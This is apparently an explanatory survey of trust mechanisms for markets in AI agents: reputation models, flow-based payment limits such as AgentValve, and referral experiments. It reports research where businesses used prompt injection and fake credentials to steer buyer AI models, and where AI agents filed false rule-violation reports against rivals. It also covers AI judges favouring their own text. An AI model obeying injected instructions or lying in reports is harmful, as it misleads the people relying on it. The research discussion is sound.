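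An agent may also keep its name after a betrayal, in which case a long record protects it. Suppose a bad report cuts a top agent's level from 1 to 0.9 but leaves its depth at 1. Its volume falls by only about 5%, whereas a new name would cut it by 99%. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, betrayal was generally worthwhile in fewer situations if the agent had to start again under a new name. A rating that averages years of reviews can therefore be a weak deterrent even if nobody changes names.

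Stakes make betrayal less profitable, but they also cost honest agents money. Suppose the agent must lock up money worth 10% of its volume, which it forfeits if it betrays its clients, and that locking up money costs 3% of the sum per period. With β at 0.9 and volume at its maximum, honesty is now worth 0.57 and betrayal about 0.555, so the agent stays honest. Locking up the stake costs the agent 5% of its fees, and a 30% stake would cost it 15%.

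Gatta and colleagues also find that larger stakes tend to reduce honest agents' effort, because they make winning more business less profitable. If locking up money costs more per period than 1 − β, a larger stake can increase the temptation to betray for agents with a lot of business. But in the slow-changing case, this never turns an honest agent dishonest as long as the stake costs less than the fees it supports. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal.

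Betrayal in this model is a deliberate theft that damages the agent's reputation at once. An unsafe AI agent instead fails by chance in 1 contract in 100, so its provider can collect the extra profit for a long time under one name. Reputation should therefore deter providers from offering unsafe agents less well than it deters theft. The model also assumes all ratings are genuine and leaves out manipulation by false identities.

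### Trust as a flow through limited links

A buyer can ask how much trust reaches a provider through the buyer's own contacts, instead of counting vouches. *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) develops the theory for informal loans. Suppose someone wants to borrow a car from an acquaintance, and their friendship is worth 2 to each of them. The owner will lend a car worth up to 2, because the borrower would keep a more valuable car and give up the friendship.

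Now suppose they have a mutual friend, who can vouch for the borrower by promising to compensate the owner if the car disappears. The borrower would pay up to 3 to keep the friend's friendship, and the friend would pay up to 4 to keep the owner's. The path through the friend therefore adds 3, the smaller of the two values, to the borrowing limit, which rises from 2 to 5.

Karlan and colleagues prove that in any network, the most one person can borrow from another is the maximum flow between them. This is the largest amount that could pass from one to the other without any link carrying more than its capacity. The maximum flow equals the minimum cut, which is the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would disconnect the borrower from the lender.

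Accomplices do not raise the limit. Suppose the borrower promises to pay a cousin a large sum if the car does not come back. This promise does not secure the car's return, because the two could keep the car and share the gain. Adding a thousand more cousins would not raise the limit either, unless some of them had their own links to the owner's side.

How much people can borrow also depends on the shape of the network. If three people all know each other through links worth 1, each can borrow up to 2 from either of the others. Someone with four friends who do not know each other can borrow only 1 from each, but has more people to ask. Close-knit networks therefore suit valuable deals, while loose ones suit small favours. A buyer of AI agents who faced large losses would need a close-knit network, and might find few agents in it.

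The earlier condition on bribed recommendations comes from this model, where the flow of trust between a candidate's friends and the employer serves as the stake. In the AI example, the flow would have to be 5,750 for a single contract. Even a flow that large would only give the endorsers a reason to report what they knew. In the model, a candidate's friends already know whether the candidate is good, but few people know whether an AI agent is safe.

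Karlan and colleagues tested the lending model with a survey of 299 households in two poor communities in Lima. Adding a strong tie to the flow between two people made a loan 2.7 times as likely, and indirect paths had similar effects to direct ones. The average loan was about 76 soles ($23), and borrowers and lenders lived in the same community, so strangers trading larger sums may behave differently.

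Bazaar applies the maximum flow to online marketplaces. If two users have completed trades worth $5 and $10 with each other, their link has a capacity of $15. Before each sale, the marketplace calculates the maximum flow between the buyer and the seller, and flags the sale if the flow is less than the price. If the sale goes ahead, the marketplace puts that capacity on hold until the buyer reports back, so the seller can't use the same trust for many sales at once. A seller can steal no more than the value of the genuine trades it has completed, however many accounts it opens.

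Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 90 days of records from eBay's UK site, covering more than 8 million auctions in five categories. Bazaar would have flagged over £164,000 of sales that later received negative feedback, while rarely affecting honest users. Some of those sales may not have been frauds, since buyers also complain about lost parcels and misunderstandings. A patient fraudster could still complete £10,000 of honest trades and then steal £10,000, much as in the model of betrayal.

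### How AgentValve limits payments

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) adapts Bazaar for AI agents that pay each other without human review. In the paper's example, a fraudster runs four accounts, joined to each other by links with a capacity of 1,000. Only two links lead from honest agents to these accounts, each with a capacity of 10.

If one honest buyer pays 10 to the first account and another pays 10 to the fourth, both links from honest agents are full. The fraudster can open a fifth account with a perfect record and many vouches from other false accounts, but any payment to it would still have to cross one of the two full links. The total at risk stays at 20 however many false accounts there are, unless the fraudster obtains more trust from an honest agent.

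AgentValve runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that can run programs. The buyer's software finds one or more paths to the provider that have enough spare capacity. A program on the blockchain then checks the paths, sends the money to the provider and reserves the same amount of capacity on each path. A simple payment costs about 4 to 21 cents to process.

The buyer then reports on the work:

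- A positive report frees the reserved capacity and adds the price paid to the capacity of a direct link from the buyer to the provider.
- A neutral report frees the capacity and adds nothing. The program treats a missing report as neutral after a deadline.
- A negative report permanently removes the reserved capacity.

Two payments can never use the same capacity at once. This limits the money that honest buyers have at risk with dishonest providers at any moment, including payments they could still make, to the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. If the fraudster cheats one buyer out of 10 and the buyer complains, only 10 remains at risk. Agents along the path lose capacity, but nobody compensates the buyer, whereas the friend in the car example would.

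The limit applies to a single moment, so losses can exceed it over time. If the fraudster does a good job for a payment of 5, the amount at risk rises from 20 to 25. If buyers do not notice the fraud before the deadline, the full capacity becomes available again, and the fraudster can take another 20.

Some trust has to exist at the start, so Zhang and colleagues assume a set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, with links to selected providers. A new provider can buy a link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, if the TrustRoot has enough left in its budget. A fraudster who wants a total capacity of 1,000 has to pay 1,000, whether they use one account or split it among a thousand. The fee works like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, but it grows with the amount at risk, so a small provider can start with a small payment. The fee deters fraud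 less when buyers are slow to notice it, because the fraudster can use the same capacity repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 false identities, using artificial networks and one built from about six months of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. They compared it with two rules that let buyers pay more to providers with more positive reviews or a higher total value of reviewed trades. Under both rules, 10,000 false identities put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one did, while under AgentValve the amount did not change. For a cut of 20, the amount at risk with 10,000 identities is 200,000 under the two rules and 20 under AgentValve. AgentValve's result follows mathematically because the researchers kept the capacity of the links from honest agents fixed. They did not test how easily a fraudster could win more trust from those agents.

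### Buyers who attack the network

Dishonest buyers can use negative reports to do damage. A buyer can pay an honest provider through a chain of honest agents, receive good work and complain anyway. The complaint removes capacity that honest buyers might have used.

AgentValve limits this attack by making dishonest buyers earn the capacity they need for it. They gain capacity into the honest part of the network only by paying honest providers and reporting good work, and each complaint sent along such a path uses some of it up. No path can have more than H links, so each unit a dishonest buyer uses up can remove at most H − 1 units from links between honest agents. Overall,

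honest capacity removed ≤ (H − 1) × total paid to honest providers.

When paths are limited to six links, a buyer that has paid honest providers 100 can remove up to 500. In artificial networks designed for the worst case, the damage reached this maximum. In the Ethereum network, it peaked at an average of 3.6 times the amount paid, because low-capacity links farther along the path restricted it.

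The attack may cost much less than the amount paid, because the buyer receives real work for its money. A provider may also refund a payment, and the refund does not remove the capacity that the payment created. A buyer can block capacity without complaining, by repeatedly making a payment and staying silent until the deadline. Zhang and colleagues leave these problems for future work.

Limiting payments to shorter paths would reduce the damage but also block honest payments. The Ethereum network had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, with a median capacity of about $12. The researchers tried 100 payments of that size or less, and 44 were impossible however long the paths were. 13 payments succeeded with a single path of at most two links, compared with 50 when up to eight paths of at most ten links each were allowed. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, every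 payment succeeded under those looser limits. A young market, where few agents have traded with each other, would therefore have to accept longer paths or block many honest payments.

### Why a payment limit does not make agents safe

A path with enough capacity is little evidence that the agent at the end of it is safe. Referrals weaken along a chain. With the 0.75 links used earlier, an agent six links away from a known safe one has only a 51% chance of being safe. AgentValve could still approve the payment, because capacity does not shrink with distance.

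An unsafe agent can also earn trust from real customers, without false identities. Suppose a buyer pays 60 per contract and reports good work after each of the first 99, which gives the buyer's direct link to the agent a capacity of 5,940. The next contract, paid for through that link, causes a loss of 9,000. The buyer complains, and the capacity falls by 60, to 5,880. The buyer can refuse to use the agent again, but other buyers' payments can still reach it through this link. AgentValve limited the payment at risk to 60, but the loss was 150 times as large.

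A designer could instead reserve capacity for the whole possible loss of 9,000. But if each successful contract still added only 60, an agent would need to complete 150 contracts to earn enough capacity for one more. An unsafe agent has a 22% chance of completing 150 without a failure. New agents could not get a first contract unless a TrustRoot or a buyer gave them a capacity of 9,000. A larger reserve also would not protect people harmed by an agent they never hired, as Scott Shambaugh was.

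## Laboratory experiments with people and with AI agents

The models so far assume that buyers draw the right conclusions from a referral or a certificate. Researchers can test this assumption in a laboratory, where they control which sellers are good, how strong the links are and what everyone knows. Some experiments use people as buyers, and newer ones use AI models.

### Hiring through links of known strength

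Dariel, Riedl and Siegenthaler (2019), in *Hiring through Referrals in a Labor Market with Adverse Selection*, built a small labour market much like the one in Montgomery's model. They ran 11 sessions at Maastricht University with 176 participants. In each session, 4 people played firms and 12 played workers for 15 periods. Each period had two hiring stages of up to two minutes, and a different six workers looked for jobs in each stage. Three of the six would produce 60 if hired and the other three would produce 20. High-output workers received 30 if they weren't hired and low-output workers received 10, so they had no reason to accept a wage below those amounts. Firms learned a worker's output only after hiring them.

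Firms posted wages that everyone in the stage could see, and each new offer had to be higher than the best one still open. In five sessions, firms could hire only in this way. In the other six, each first-stage worker was linked to one second-stage worker, who had the same output with probability 0.75. In those sessions, a firm could send private offers to the worker linked to its own first-stage recruit as well as post public ones.

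Hiring a high-output worker created a gain of 30, and hiring a low-output worker created 10. With four firms and three high-output workers in each stage, the largest possible gain was 100. The table gives the results for the last ten periods, after participants had some practice.

| | No links, stage 1 | No links, stage 2 | Links, stage 1 | Links, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-output share of hires | 25% | 22% | 35% | 34% |
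| Average wage, high-output hires | 30.9 | 31.4 | 31.1 | 32.0 |
| Average wage, low-output hires | 24.3 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 21.6 |
| Share of possible gain achieved | 53% | 52% | 63% | 62% |

When links existed, about 1.1 of the 3.7 hires in an average second stage (roughly 30%) came through a referral. Of the referred workers, 61% were high-output, compared with 23% of those hired publicly in the same stage. Firms were 35 percentage points more likely to make referral offers if their first recruit was high-output.

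The 61% is below the link's strength of 75% mainly because firms also made low private offers, which appealed only to low-output workers. Dariel and colleagues' figures imply that about 85% of referred workers who earned at least 30 were high-output. Only 51% of workers at the same wages were high-output in the market without links. The 85% is higher than the link's strength probably because firms tended to start with low offers, which some low-output workers accepted before the offers reached 30.

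Links also raised firms' offers in the first stage, before anyone could use them, because a high-output recruit would provide a useful link later. In sessions with links, 26% of first-stage offers were at least 30, compared with 14% in sessions without them. Montgomery's model predicts this increase, but low-output workers also benefited, with 44% of those hired in the first stage earning 30 or more, compared with 30% without links. Similarly, buyers who hope for good referrals later might pay more for their first AI agent, and some of the extra money would go to unsafe providers.

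### Why firms still made too many poor hires

Even without referrals, firms could have gained more if they had all offered 30 from the start. Every worker would have had reason to accept, and firms would have hired two workers of each type on average, for a gain of 80. Firms actually gained about 53 without links and 63 with them, so referrals recovered a little over a third of the gain lost to low offers.

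Firms almost always opened with low wages and raised them only near the end of the two minutes. A firm that hired at less than 30 could count on a profit of about 20. One that paid 30 or more had roughly even odds of earning 47 or 7, for an average of 27. Many firms preferred the safe 20, and Dariel and colleagues found that this implies a level of risk aversion typical of other experiments.

Low-output workers took about half of the jobs at a wage of 30, even though more than half of those workers had already taken jobs by the time wages reached that level. Those who remained accepted faster because a wage of 30 was worth 20 more to them than unemployment, while high-output workers gained nothing by taking it. Unsafe AI providers have a similar reason to accept quickly, since they earn 40 more per contract than safe ones at the same price.

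Firms in the experiment risked little by choosing badly. A firm received 20 extra points for every hire, so it made a profit of 10 even on a low-output worker paid 30. In the AI example, a buyer who pays 60 for an agent with a 75% chance of being safe gains 17.5 on average, but has a 1-in-400 chance of losing 9,000 on each contract. A small buyer as cautious as these firms might well refuse unless it had a promise of compensation or a more accurate endorsement than the averages suggest it needs.

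### People who ignore good information

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to choose among AI systems whose quality was hidden. Each participant made 30 judgements online: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each judgement, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. A correct answer earned ten pence. The ten systems changed after every decision, so participants could learn how common poor systems were, but not which ones to avoid.

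Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. For each number of poor systems, 50 participants saw only the systems' names and another 50 also saw an accuracy score. All the good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, which did well on tests and failed in use. A high score therefore tripled the odds that a system was good, as the careful endorser did in the AI market example.

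Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. If so, delegating was worthwhile when the chosen system had at least a 53% chance of being good, close to the 5/9 needed for trade in the AI example. The table shows what participants could expect from delegating and how often they delegated, with the two groups combined.

| Poor systems out of ten | Accuracy of a random system | Accuracy of a system with a high score | Decisions delegated |
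|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

A typical participant would have earned the most by delegating everything when three systems were poor and nothing when nine were. When six were poor, delegating made sense only for those who could see the scores. Participants adjusted in the right direction but far too little. Those who saw only names overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates hardly improved with practice.

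The scores did not change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. Participants with scores got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten than those without when three systems were poor, and 0.8 more when six were. This was enough to offset the increase in poor systems from three to six. With nine poor systems, the scores made no clear difference. In that market, a ratio of 3 raises the chance that a system is good from 10% to only 25%, so even a perfectly rational participant should have ignored the AI.

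Another 30 participants faced nine poor systems and one good one, but saw enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. On average, they got about 22 out of 30 answers right, compared with the 27 they could have expected by always delegating to it. This implies they were right on only about half of the decisions they made themselves.

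Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons, but did not test these explanations. Participants' stated willingness to take risks did not predict how much they delegated. The group was small, and seeing nine bad systems may have put some people off the tenth.

### What disbelief does to an endorsement

In the AI market example, an accurate endorser can still fail if buyers give its endorsements too little weight. Suppose a fifth of agents are safe and an endorsement multiplies the odds by 10. An endorsed agent then has a 71% chance of being safe and is worth 74 to a buyer. If buyers act as though the endorsement multiplied the odds by only 3, they put the chance at 43% and will pay at most 49. Safe providers need at least 60, so nobody trades. An even more accurate endorser would not help unless buyers noticed the improvement.

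Disbelief also raises the cost of an endorsement per contract, because fewer buyers sign. The 299 trials that expose most unsafe agents cost 17,940, or about 18 per contract if the certificate covers 1,000 contracts. If buyers sign only 58% of those contracts, the cost rises to about 31 per signed contract. At a price of 100, a safe provider would then keep 9 per contract instead of 22.

Compensation could get around the problem. A buyer who is sure of receiving 9,000 after a failure can pay up to 100 for an agent without believing anything about its safety. The buyer must still believe that the money is there, but that may be easier to check than the agent's safety. A registry could also show only endorsed agents by default, so that buyers would have to make an effort to ignore the endorsement. This relies on a good endorser, because a careless one would mislead buyers who kept the default.

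### AI models as buyers

An AI model that buys for someone could in principle apply Bayes' rule without getting tired or wanting to stay in control. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how such buyers behave. Some AI models act for customers who want particular dishes or building services, and others act for the businesses. The customer's model searches the listings, questions businesses, receives offers and pays. The customer benefits only if the business supplies everything the customer asked for, including extras such as parking.

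In one test, a business put false claims in its description, including invented awards, safety certificates and customer reviews, and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most direct attacks used prompt injection, in which the description contained text that looked like instructions telling the customer's model to choose that business.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, though the strongest injected instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much easier to manipulate, and injected instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and reviews also led GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send it more payments.

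A buyer needs to recognize real credentials as well as resist fake ones. The credentials in this test were always false, so a model that ignored every credential would have scored as well as one that could tell real from fake. In the AI market example, a model that ignored credentials would give every endorsement a ratio of 1 and would buy nothing when half the agents were safe. A fairer test would mix true and false credentials and let the model check them with the issuer.

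The models had a larger weakness, unrelated to false claims, which was a bias toward the first offer they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though it was 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. If an unsafe provider answers first, endorsing its slower rival does not help, because the buyer's model never compares the two.

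Longer lists of options also led to worse choices. When the market returned 100 search results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. But when the market supplied only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

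These results suggest using endorsements to decide which agents a buyer's model sees, before any offers arrive. This filter would work even if the model gave endorsements too little weight or took the first offer. But the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The simulated businesses also had no history, so no model could learn from a bad purchase.

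### AI models that favour their own work

An AI model can also be the endorser, for example by judging whether an agent's output is good enough. Such a judge may favour text like its own. According to a summary in *AI Research Briefs*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) gave AI models pairs of texts describing the same item, one written by a person and one by an AI model. GPT-4 preferred the AI-written description for 87–88% of products and the AI-written abstract for 77% of scientific papers.

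Those percentages alone do not prove bias, since the AI-written texts may have been better. But a judge that usually prefers AI output would choose badly on tasks that people do better, and some such tasks still seem to exist. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six recent models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

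*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* describes an earlier experiment that measured models' preference for their own text by having them score summaries of the same article from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 3 and another model's summary a 2, the other model's share of the total is 0.4. A share of 0.5 would mean no preference. GPT-4 was also much better than two weaker models at recognising its own text.

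None of these experiments asked a model to judge whether an agent was safe, but a similar bias in safety judgements would change how informative an AI's endorsement is. Suppose an AI endorser would normally pass 75% of safe agents and 25% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 3. If favouritism doubles the odds that it passes an agent built on its own base model, it passes about 86% of the safe ones and 40% of the unsafe ones, and the ratio falls to 2.1. If bias halves the odds for agents built on other models, it passes 60% of the safe ones and 14% of the unsafe ones, and the ratio rises to 4.2. A buyer should therefore put more weight on an AI endorser's approval of an agent built on a different base model. The endorser may also miss the same problems as agents that share its base model, which is a further reason to discount its approval of them.

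### AI agents that report each other

A stake or a reputation deters false vouches only if someone reports failures truthfully. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when competing AI agents make these reports. In three simulated settings, agents promoted products on social media, competed to answer users' questions, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Half the agents were good and half were bad, and any agent could report another for breaking the rules.

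Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. They instructed some to win aggressively, sometimes adding a hint or an order to misuse the reports. They gave others extra training on bad medical advice or insecure code, which was unrelated to any of the settings. In the first two settings, even the agents with this extra training filed many false reports against their competitors. Under a rule that removed any reported agent, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

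In the fishing setting, the specially trained agents mostly told the truth. An agent that takes too many fish leaves fewer for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offenders. In the social media setting, an agent gains when any competitor is removed, whether or not that competitor broke a rule. This supports the economic models in which honesty depends on what a reporter gains, and suggests that providers' reports about their direct rivals are unreliable.

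The researchers compared five rules for handling reports. The table shows how well each rule singled out the specially trained bad agents over 15 rounds. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | Social media | Answering questions | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small AI model check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
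| Check, and remove reporters whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Check, and weight reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with rising penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing reporters for one failed report worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system. But good agents and the checker sometimes make mistakes, and in the question-answering setting this rule did worse than chance. The rule with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, though no rule was best everywhere.

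### How heavily to punish a false report

The last two rules give each reporter a reputation based on v, the number of its reports that passed the check, and a penalty for those that failed:

reputation = (2 + v)/(3 + v + penalty).

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. If each false report adds 1 to the penalty, an agent can lie in almost a third of its reports and still keep its reputation above that level indefinitely. Adding 3 for each false report lowers the limit to a seventh, so a heavier fixed penalty reduces the abuse but doesn't end it. With the heavier penalty, the reputation of an agent that lies half the time settles at 0.25, and continuing to lie at that rate doesn't lower it further.

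Under the rule with rising penalties, the first false report adds a penalty of 3, the second 6, the third 9 and so on. After ten true reports and ten false ones, an agent has a reputation of about 0.07, compared with 0.28 under the fixed penalty of 3. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the reputation of any agent that keeps lying at a steady rate eventually falls towards zero.

The proof also applies to an honest reporter that keeps making mistakes. If 5% of its reports fail the check, its reputation is about 0.68 after 100 reports, barely above where it started. After 200 it is 0.54, and a report from it alone no longer triggers a check. This matters little in a simulation of 15 rounds, but in a registry that ran for years, the busiest honest reporters would lose the ability to trigger a check alone. Letting old mistakes expire could prevent this, but it would also help a patient liar.

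The same formula could score endorsers by counting vouches that held up and vouches that failed. But vouches would be harder to check than behavior in the simulations, where a model could read an agent's recent posts and see whether they broke a rule. A vouch for an agent that fails in 1 contract in 100 will usually look correct for a long time, so a false endorser would collect credit for vouches that had not failed yet.

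### Assigned types, visible failures and small stakes

In all the experiments that varied quality, researchers decided which workers and AI systems were good. Real providers choose how much to spend on safety, and once an endorsement lets them charge for it, they may either spend more on it or spend the money on getting endorsed instead. Dariel and colleagues also set the strength of the link at 0.75 and told all participants. Their experiment is good evidence of how people use a link of that strength, but nobody has measured how similar two AI agents from the same developer are.

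Failures were much easier to see in these experiments than they would be in practice. Firms in the hiring experiment learned a worker's output as soon as they hired them. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment learned after every decision whether the answer was right, and a poor system was 8.5 times as likely as a good one to be wrong. The participants still misjudged how many systems were poor. A buyer who gives 30 contracts to an agent that fails in 1 of 100 would presumably learn even less, because the buyer has a 74% chance of seeing no failure.

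The sums were small too. Participants in the hiring experiment earned 19 euros on average, and those choosing AI systems earned about £4.40. People might study an endorsement more carefully before a purchase that could cost them 9,000, or they might not buy at all.

Small sums matter even more for endorsers' honesty, which the experiments with human buyers did not test. The links in the hiring experiment worked automatically, without a referrer who could lie, and the researchers supplied the accuracy scores, so nobody could sell a false vouch.

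## Field experiments on paying referrers and auditors

Economists have also tested referrals and audits in real markets, where referrers choose whom to recommend and auditors can gain by lying. A referrer can help a buyer by recommending someone good, which reduces adverse selection, or by pressing that person to behave well afterwards, which reduces moral hazard. The distinction matters for AI because a friend can't shame software into keeping a promise, as they could a person.

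### Who can pick a good worker

Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, studied selection on its own in Kolkata, India. They paid 561 men 135 rupees each (about $3, more than a typical day's income) to answer a survey and solve four puzzles with coloured squares. They then offered each man a finder's fee to bring back a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles. They randomly assigned each man either a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, or 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50, depending on how well the person he brought did. About 72% of the men came back with someone.

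Before the friend started, the researchers told both men that the referrer would receive the full bonus whatever the result. The referrer then had no reason to coach his friend or share the bonus in return for a good score, so any effect of the bonus on scores should reflect whom he chose.

On average, friends did no better when the fee depended on their score. But the larger bonus helped when the referrer was good at the puzzles himself. For a referrer who scored one standard deviation above average (better than about five people in six), the larger bonus raised the friend's score by an estimated 0.29 standard deviations or so. With a fixed fee, skilled referrers brought friends who were hardly better than other referrers' friends.

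Able referrers also had some idea of how their friends would do. Friends they expected to solve all four puzzles scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than friends they expected to solve none. Less able referrers' predictions had no clear relation to the results. The friends' age, education, occupation, income and scores on two reasoning tests did not explain the able referrers' success, so an employer could not easily have made the same choices from a CV.

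The larger bonus also raised the share of referrers who brought a coworker by about 8 percentage points, from 13%, and lowered the share who brought a relative by about 7 points, from 15%. Less able referrers made the same switch but gained nothing from it, since the larger bonus did not help them identify who was good at puzzles.

A referrer's own score was a poor guide to his friend's. The correlation between the two was only 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the AI example, a link that joins agents of the same type with probability 0.75 gives a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of 0.575, which would make an agent linked to a known safe one worth 61.75, barely more than a safe provider's costs of 60. Puzzle scores don't measure safety, but the low correlation suggests that a buyer should not assume links are strong without measuring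 them.

### Choosing borrowers and pressing them to repay

Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals: Peer Screening and Enforcement in a Consumer Credit Field Experiment*, separately measured the effects of peer selection and peer enforcement on loan repayment. They worked with Opportunity Finance, a South African lender whose loans averaged about 3,500 rand ($400) and lasted about ten months. The lender gave 4,408 borrowers a card to pass on to a friend; 430 friends applied, and the lender approved 245.

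The lender offered half the referrers a bonus of 100 rand ($12) if it approved their friend's loan, and the other half the same bonus if the friend repaid on time. It changed some of these terms after approving the loan, when the referrer could no longer choose a different friend. It told half the referrers with an approval bonus that they would get another 100 rand if the friend repaid. It paid half of those with a repayment bonus immediately, so they no longer had anything to gain from repayment.

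The table shows the share of loans that the lender wrote off as unrecoverable. Differences between the columns reflect whom the referrers chose, and differences between the rows reflect what the referrers did after the loans were approved.

| | Chose a friend expecting a bonus for approval | Chose a friend expecting a bonus for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to gain from repayment after approval | 15.5% | 18.8% |
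| Bonus for repayment after approval | 4.7% | 9.2% |

Across all groups combined, write-offs fell by about 10 percentage points when referrers could still earn a repayment bonus after the loan was approved. The bonus was only about 3% of the average loan, and Bryan and colleagues estimate that the fall in default was worth around 500 rand per loan. Referrers could not have achieved this by giving borrowers the bonus, so they probably pressured their friends to repay. The lender kept using the repayment bonus after the trial.

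Referrers who expected a repayment bonus when choosing a friend did not bring in people with fewer write-offs. The estimate is a rise of 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4 to a rise of 12, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful improvement in selection. Referrers do seem to have tried to choose well, since those who expected the bonus brought more coworkers and fellow churchgoers and fewer relatives, much as in Kolkata.

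The trial's success with enforcement does not carry over to AI agents. A referrer that learned its bonus depended on an agent's clean record could do little to improve that record once the agent was at work. It might press the provider to fix a fault, if it knew about the fault and was an important customer. Otherwise, the bonus could help only by improving the referrer's choice of agent, and this trial found no such benefit.

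### What a referral reveals about online workers

In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) found nearly the opposite in three field experiments in an online labour market. The experiments involved 1,266 people, counting referrers, referred workers and unreferred workers, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*. Pallais explained in a 2014 draft that the researchers hired workers, asked them to refer others, and hired every applicant. Ordinary employers reject some applicants, which makes it hard to compare referred applicants with the rest.

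Referred workers performed better and were less likely to quit, partly because referrals selected workers who were better in ways their observable characteristics did not show. Pallais and Sands also designed an experiment to test whether referred workers tried harder because their performance might affect their referrer. Workers answered questions about an airline's website every other day for 12 days. The researchers randomly assigned referred workers to two conditions, one of which was designed to minimise the referrer's influence, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. They found no evidence of this effect on effort.

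Referred workers did particularly well when they worked directly with the person who had referred them. The same might be true of AI agents if a provider recommends agents that it has already connected to its own. Such compatibility would make the pair more useful to a buyer, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agents are safe.

### What a larger bonus buys

Friebel and colleagues tested bonuses on a much larger scale, in all 238 stores of a grocery chain in Eastern Europe with more than 10,000 workers. For 13 months, some stores had no referral programme, some only encouraged referrals, and some also paid one of three bonuses. The largest bonus was worth 40% of a month's pay after tax. The chain paid a bonus only if the referrer and the recruit both stayed for at least five months.

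Encouragement without money produced no referrals. Even the largest bonus brought in only 5% of new hires, partly because workers had a low opinion of the jobs and hesitated to recommend them to friends. Referred workers were 45% less likely to leave than similar workers hired in other ways, but this advantage shrank as the bonus grew.

Friebel and colleagues explain the trade-off by supposing that workers recommend a friend only if the match seems good enough, and that a larger bonus lowers this threshold. The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose a referrer loses reputation worth 40 whenever an agent it recommends proves unsafe. For a fee of 10, it will recommend only agents it thinks are at least 75% likely to be safe, while for a fee of 20, 50% is enough. If its estimates are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the higher fee doubles the number of agents it recommends but lowers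 the share that are safe from 87.5% to 75%.

Workers hired without a referral accounted for about 95% of the programme's financial gain. Staff turnover fell by about 15% in stores with the programme, and it fell even in stores where nobody made a referral. In surveys, workers suggested they felt respected because the chain had asked for their help with hiring. AI agents do not stay in a job because they feel respected, so a buyer should expect only the small part of the gain that came from better recruits.

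Asking for a particular kind of candidate can help more than paying extra. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder found that men in Malawi referred few women, although they could refer qualified women when an employer asked for them. A buyer worried that its agents share faults could likewise ask referrers for agents built on a different base model.

### Whether referrers can see hidden quality

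The trials had conflicting results on whether referrers know anything useful that a buyer does not, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Pallais and Sands compared referred workers with unreferred ones, whereas the trials in Kolkata and South Africa compared referrers who were offered different terms. A referral can be informative even if paying the referrer for results does not make it more so.

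The South African referrals were informative in this sense. The lender approved about 55% of referred applicants, compared with 23% of walk-in applicants. But it based those approvals on credit scores, including credit bureau scores, so the referrals may only have given it information it could get anyway. The approval rate for referred applicants may also have been higher because all the referrers had themselves passed the lender's checks, and people with good credit may tend to know each other.

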